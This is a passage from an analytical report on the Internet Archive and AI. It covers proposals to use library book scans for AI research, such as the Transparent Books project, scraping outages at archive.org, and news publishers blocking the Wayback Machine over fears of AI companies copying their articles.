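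The same approach could work for chatbots. A program could take a claim from a chatbot's answer, search the scanned books for it and show the reader the page. The Archive already stores the position of each word, so the program could also highlight the sentence.

OCR errors would make quotations harder to check, however. If the software reads 99 percent of letters correctly, as in the earlier illustration, it has only about a 37 percent chance of reading a 100-letter quotation, or about twenty words, without a mistake. A checker that required an exact match would reject most genuine quotations of that length, so it would have to accept near matches, and then it might miss a small but important change made by a chatbot. Finding the passage also doesn't prove that the claim is true, since the book may be wrong or out of date. For many recent books, the Archive could show only a short extract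 because of the ruling against its lending.

### Cohen's plan for library books

Dan Cohen, the dean of the library at Northeastern University, has worked on a similar idea with Dave Hansen, who runs Authors Alliance. In *Books are Big AI's Achilles' Heel*, Cohen and Hansen (2024) argued that AI companies have money and data centers but lack good text, which libraries have plenty of. Google has scans of over 40 million books, and its partner libraries hold copies of them. Cohen and Hansen suggested that a group of libraries could make such scans available for AI, perhaps with different terms for academic researchers, small firms and large companies.

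The plan narrowed as it developed. The Mellon Foundation funded a year of workshops and interviews, and the team published its framework in April 2026. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) reports that the people consulted consistently asked for a service for academic and nonprofit researchers. Case law also supports this focus, because courts have been most favorable to noncommercial research, and Authors Alliance advises extra care with any commercial use.

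Researchers would get books in bulk through a secure system that checks who they are and guards against infringement. Cohen (2026), in *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest*, also wants to serve people who will never train a model. A student might use AI to find the right book and then read it, or question an AI about the hundred books on a thesis topic. These uses may matter more than training, because far more people want to find a book than to build a language model.

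In August 2026 the Mellon Foundation gave $5 million to put the plan into practice, in a project called Transparent Books. Most of the infrastructure already exists at HathiTrust, which American research libraries set up to store the books Google had scanned for them. Northeastern will build the search and text-mining tools, and Authors Alliance (2026) will lead the work on policy. The two projects compare as follows:

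| | Kahle's lab | Transparent Books |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Government documents, gray literature and web pages from many libraries | HathiTrust's 19 million scanned volumes |
| Money | Contributions from participating organizations | $5 million over five years |
| Computing | GPUs for the lab | HathiTrust's existing systems, plus new tools |
| First users | Climate researchers | Academic and other noncommercial users |

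The grant is $1 million a year, about a thirtieth of what the Archive spends. Cohen and Hansen wrote in 2024 that the latest AI models already cost billions, so Transparent Books will not build a rival to them and plans to support specialized models instead. The planners' 2025 article in EDUCAUSE Review, *Building The Public Interest Corpus for AI and Computational Research*, suggested that a small model trained on books about one topic, such as the Victorian period, might do better on that topic than a general chatbot. General models have improved a lot since then, so someone would need to test this again before spending much of the grant on it.

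Old contracts are another obstacle. HathiTrust warns that restrictions may apply to reusing the scans and OCR text of books that Google digitized. Libraries accepted Google's terms because it paid for the scanning, and Authors Alliance says some of these terms have limited library services more than necessary.

In Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026), Klosek warns that many proposals in Congress on the transparency and origin of training data could halt university research. She points out that libraries already document where their collections come from.

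Transparent Books has money, a large collection and a fairly safe legal position, but it secured them partly by excluding the start-ups that Kahle wants to help. If a graduate student trains a useful model on HathiTrust's books and then wants to found a company, she may have to start again with other data because of the noncommercial terms, while Google will still have its 40 million scans.

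## Can the Archive stay open when AI companies may be copying from it?

On a Sunday in May 2023, someone downloading files from the Internet Archive knocked the whole site offline twice. Kahle wrote that day that 64 virtual computers rented from Amazon's cloud service had sent tens of thousands of requests per second for the OCR files of public domain works. The site was down for about an hour. Engineers blocked their addresses, but a couple of hours later another 64 did the same and took the site down again.

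The Archive first blamed an AI company for the outage, then said the culprit "may not have been an AI company, maybe just an eager user", according to The Desk's *Scrapers briefly cause outage at Internet Archive* (2023). The Archive did track down the people responsible. Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, later told Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business, that they had apologized, stopped and made a donation. A reader quotes his account in a comment on Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*.

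Kahle asked bulk users to start slowly, to email the Archive before a large project, and to get in touch if they were blocked instead of starting again. Going slowly would have inconvenienced them very little. Requesting one file from each of the 35 million texts the Archive held in 2022 takes half an hour at 20,000 requests a second and four days at 100 a second, a delay that would matter to hardly any research project.

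Other open collections have the same trouble. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of the web for anyone to analyze, reported in November 2023 that its storage could handle thousands of requests per second but slowed down at tens of thousands. After a series of similar reports, GLAM-E Lab surveyed galleries, libraries, archives and museums. Respondents worried that AI bots would keep raising the cost of putting collections online, but they were reluctant to require logins, partly because this would put off the people they want to reach.

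### Reddit and the newspapers

Publishers complain that even if they keep AI crawlers off their own sites, the crawlers may still be able to copy the same articles from the Wayback Machine.

Reddit acted on this first, on August 11, 2025. It stopped the Archive from saving discussions, comments and user profiles, leaving only the homepage available to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025). Reddit sells AI companies access to its posts, so free copies elsewhere could cost it money.

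In January 2026 Nieman Lab reported that several big news publishers were also limiting the Archive. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes much of the article, and Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* has the details on the Financial Times. The publishers used three methods. The mildest is to list the Archive's crawlers in robots.txt, which is a request to stay away that they can ignore. With a "hard block", the publisher's server rejects the crawlers' requests. The third limits what people can retrieve from the Archive, including pages saved years ago.

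| Publisher | What it did |
|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | Listed the Archive's crawlers in robots.txt during 2025; some of its papers are also excluded from the Wayback Machine |
| The New York Times | Hard-blocks the crawlers, and added one to robots.txt at the end of 2025 |
| Financial Times | Blocks all bots from its paywalled articles, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Archive |
| The Guardian | Took steps to remove its articles from the Archive's data interface and from the Wayback Machine's search by web address |

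The Guardian worked with the Archive on its changes, and the newspaper's homepages and topic pages stay in the Wayback Machine. It was mainly concerned about the Archive's data interface (API), which lets programs request saved material automatically. Robert Hahn, the paper's head of business affairs and licensing, called this an "obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines. He considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is less well structured.

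Exclusion can be worse for readers than a hard block. Someone who looks up the Des Moines Register, a USA Today Co. paper, gets a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". The Archive may still hold the pages, but the public can't see them.

### How many sites block the Archive?

*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that 382 news sites, 342 of them local, were limiting the Archive's access by May 2026. Deck and Tameez, who report for Nieman Lab, had started in January with a database of robots.txt files from 1,167 news sites, compiled by the journalist Ben Welsh. They found that 241 of those sites disallowed at least one of four crawler names that a tracking service had linked to the Archive.

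Most of those 241 sites reflect one company's decision. USA Today Co. owned 87 percent of them, or about 210. It also owned 18 percent of the whole database, which is again about 210, so nearly all of its sites must have had the block. Among the other 957 sites, only about 31 did, or 3 percent. (The May article gives the company's share as about 80 percent, which would make it 5 percent.)

Part of the increase since January may come from a more thorough search. Deck and Tameez found some of the 141 additional sites by checking files outside the database, and they added another crawler, Heritrix, to their list of crawlers after confirming that it belonged to the Archive. But blocking has clearly spread beyond one company, because the list of sites now includes some owned by five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States.

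The crawlers' names also cause confusion. Graham says the Wayback Machine uses neither "ia_archiverbot", the name Sandlin gives for the Archive's crawler, nor "ia_archiver-web.archive.org". Nieman Lab still counts the second name because publishers list it believing this blocks the Archive. A site that lists only a wrong name does not block the Archive, so the 382 counts attempts to block it, whether or not they worked.

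Other counts use different units. Fortune (2026) cites Wired's figure of 23 news organizations and places them among the 241 sites, but one organization can own hundreds of sites. Neither figure is complete. Nieman Lab's sample is 93 percent American, though heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that European media are on the list too.

Publishers aren't responsible for every gap in the Archive's record. The Wayback Machine saved the Kyiv Post's homepage 85 times a day in early 2025 but only about once a day between May 17 and October 1, and on 52 days it saved nothing. Nieman Lab's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* attributes the decline in homepage captures to a breakdown in the Archive's own projects.

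### What the publishers say

The New York Times told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content — including by AI companies — without authorization". The Atlantic has also blocked the Wayback Machine. The magazine's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, called the service "an amazing resource" in a video quoted by the Internet Archive, but said that anything on it would go to the big AI companies and to everyone building a smaller AI product.

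Money is a large part of this. A publisher that wants to sell licenses to AI companies has to keep them from getting its articles free elsewhere. The hedge fund Alden Global Capital owns two of the local chains on Nieman Lab's list, and in July 2025 it ran an editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers demanding that AI companies ask permission and pay. Both chains are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in the same case as the Times. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that thin profit margins have made news publishers more protective of their intellectual property.

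Another objection is that a newspaper can disallow AI crawlers in its robots.txt, but this doesn't protect the copies of its articles on archive.org, where crawlers follow the Archive's file instead. In January 2026 that file allowed all crawlers, including those of the major AI companies, and included the message "Welcome to the Archive! Please crawl our files." A critic in *Reddit Will Block the Internet Archive* asks why the Archive doesn't repeat the original site's policy. This is a fair question, and Graham's published replies don't answer it.

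### Are the fears "unfounded"?

Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He says the Archive built the Wayback Machine for human readers and uses rate limits, filters and monitoring to prevent abuse. Staff respond to new scraping patterns as they appear. He told Deck and Tameez that the Archive also limits bulk downloads and works with companies such as Cloudflare to watch for bots. The Archive's terms of use allow only scholarship and research.

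There is little evidence so far that AI companies have taken news articles from the Wayback Machine. No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that its articles were taken, and The Guardian said it was acting as a precaution. But the Archive overstates the case on its help page, where it presents Deck as explaining that the concerns are unfounded. In the interview quoted there, Deck says only that many publishers acted out of fear and that none could point to direct evidence.

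Publishers would struggle to find such evidence even if the copying were common. The Guardian can see in its server logs that the Archive's crawler collects its articles, but not who later downloads them from the Archive. Only the Archive can see that, and it could help settle the matter by publishing how much automated traffic it blocks and how much of that comes from AI companies.

Reddit is the only large site that says it has seen this copying. *Reddit blocks Internet Archive to end sneaky AI scraping*, in Ars Technica, quotes a spokesperson saying the company was aware of "instances where AI companies violate platform policies" by scraping the Wayback Machine. Reddit did not name the companies, and it has a commercial reason to want the archived copies gone. Still, its claim is specific and concerns past events, so "unfounded" is too strong a word.

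A 2023 Washington Post analysis also found material from the Archive in AI training data, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. As Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* explains, the Post studied C4, which Google made by filtering one snapshot of Common Crawl. The archived pages therefore probably got into C4 indirectly, when Common Crawl's crawler visited the Archive like any other website, so the analysis doesn't show that an AI company targeted the Wayback Machine for news. Graham's safeguards also have to stop ordinary, well-behaved crawlers to keep archived articles out of training data.

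The safeguards can also shut out legitimate readers. In a comment on Techdirt's article about the blocks, an anonymous reader complained of being locked out for 15 minutes after opening two archived articles, and again after opening one more. This is only one complaint, but a historian comparing twenty versions of a story could easily look like a bot.

### Do the blocks erase history without stopping AI?

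The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks publishers that block the Archive are punishing the wrong party. In an essay republished on Techdirt as *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026), EFF policy analyst Joe Mullin compares them to a newspaper that forbids libraries to keep copies. News sites often change or remove stories without saying so, and the Wayback Machine may have the only record of the original wording. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles saved there.

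Mullin also relies on the Google Books ruling to argue that archiving the web is legal. Even if he is right, the ruling doesn't help the Archive get past a hard block. Fair use can protect the Archive from a lawsuit over a copy it has made, but it doesn't oblige the Times to send the page to the Archive's crawler.

The claim that blocking won't stop AI is mostly right. AI companies can still try to scrape the newspapers directly, and a website administrator commenting on Techdirt says that AI crawlers have got around every defense he has tried, partly by routing requests through home internet connections. There are also other collections, such as Common Crawl, the subject of *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). But 240 of the 241 sites in Nieman Lab's January count disallow Common Crawl too. Publishers are trying to block every free way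 of getting their articles, which might raise the price of a license even if some copying continues.

The loss to history is more certain, though it will vary a lot between papers. The Times will probably keep most of its own articles, although one of its senior researchers told Graham that the Wayback Machine has Times material the paper can't find in its own archives. A small local paper is more likely to close and shut down its website. More than 2,100 American newspapers have closed since 2004, and local sites make up nine-tenths of Nieman Lab's list. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, wrote in a petition signed by more than 200 journalists that he relies heavily on old stories from defunct outlets.

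But the Wayback Machine was never a complete record. The Archive's help page cites a Pew Research Center study in which about a quarter of the web pages sampled from a ten-year period had disappeared. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15 percent of the missing pages, and AI did not cause the loss of the rest.

Newsrooms could preserve more of their own work. The Archive is working with the Poynter Institute (a journalism school) and the association Investigative Reporters and Editors to train 300 news organizations in preservation during 2026 and 2027, according to Poynter (2025). The partners held a national summit on local news in June 2026. Training will help papers that want to keep their work, but it won't do much for a paper if its next owner takes the site offline.

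### Can the Archive welcome robots and restrict them?

In 2023 the Archive wanted "to let the robots read", but it now reassures publishers that it works to keep commercial scrapers out. Critics could reasonably ask which position it believes in.

One answer is that the Archive can let anyone read its files and still ask them not to overload its servers. In the 2023 outage, the files were in the public domain, so copyright was not an issue, and Kahle objected only to the speed. He wanted AI companies as partners, and had proposed that year that they use the Archive's collections to check what their chatbots say.

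But server capacity doesn't explain the rest of the Archive's policy. A company that downloads one news page per second puts almost no strain on the servers, yet it would have more than 31 million pages after a year. Publishers fear this kind of slow copying, and the Archive's terms of use prohibit it if the purpose is commercial. This limits who may read and why, which is much closer to what the publishers want than to "let the robots read".

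The Archive can defend such a limit. It depends on the goodwill of the people whose sites it copies, and a library may promise more restraint than the law requires to keep that goodwill. But the ban applies to start-ups as well as large companies, and Kahle wants start-ups to build on library collections. Under a clearer policy, the Archive could offer public domain books and government documents in bulk to anyone who downloads them at a reasonable speed, and limit recent news to readers and approved researchers. It could then put these rules in its robots.txt, which now allows crawlers that its terms of use prohibit.

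Kahle has opposed one tool that might help. In July 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, was discussing whether to add AI terms to robots.txt. Kahle (2025), in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, told the group's mailing list that this "hijacks robots.txt" to make money and would encourage governments to make the file legally binding. He pointed out that the files are often wrong, as when a technician adds a rule to fix a temporary problem and nobody removes it. At the Library of Congress, a deputy librarian could not get such a rule lifted from a collection of public domain works, even though the rule went against the library's policy.

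That is a good reason not to turn robots.txt into law, but a weaker one for keeping AI terms out of a voluntary standard. If a newspaper could say "archive this, but don't train on it", and the Archive passed that instruction on with each saved page, the newspaper would have less reason to shut the Archive out. Crawlers that ignore robots.txt now would ignore this instruction too.

The administrator who commented on Techdirt suggests a simpler arrangement, which he says he already has with some academics. Publishers would give the Archive a private feed of everything they publish, and the Archive would keep it closed for an agreed period. This would preserve the record for historians without giving AI companies anything new to scrape. But reporters would lose out, because they often need to check what an article said the day before.
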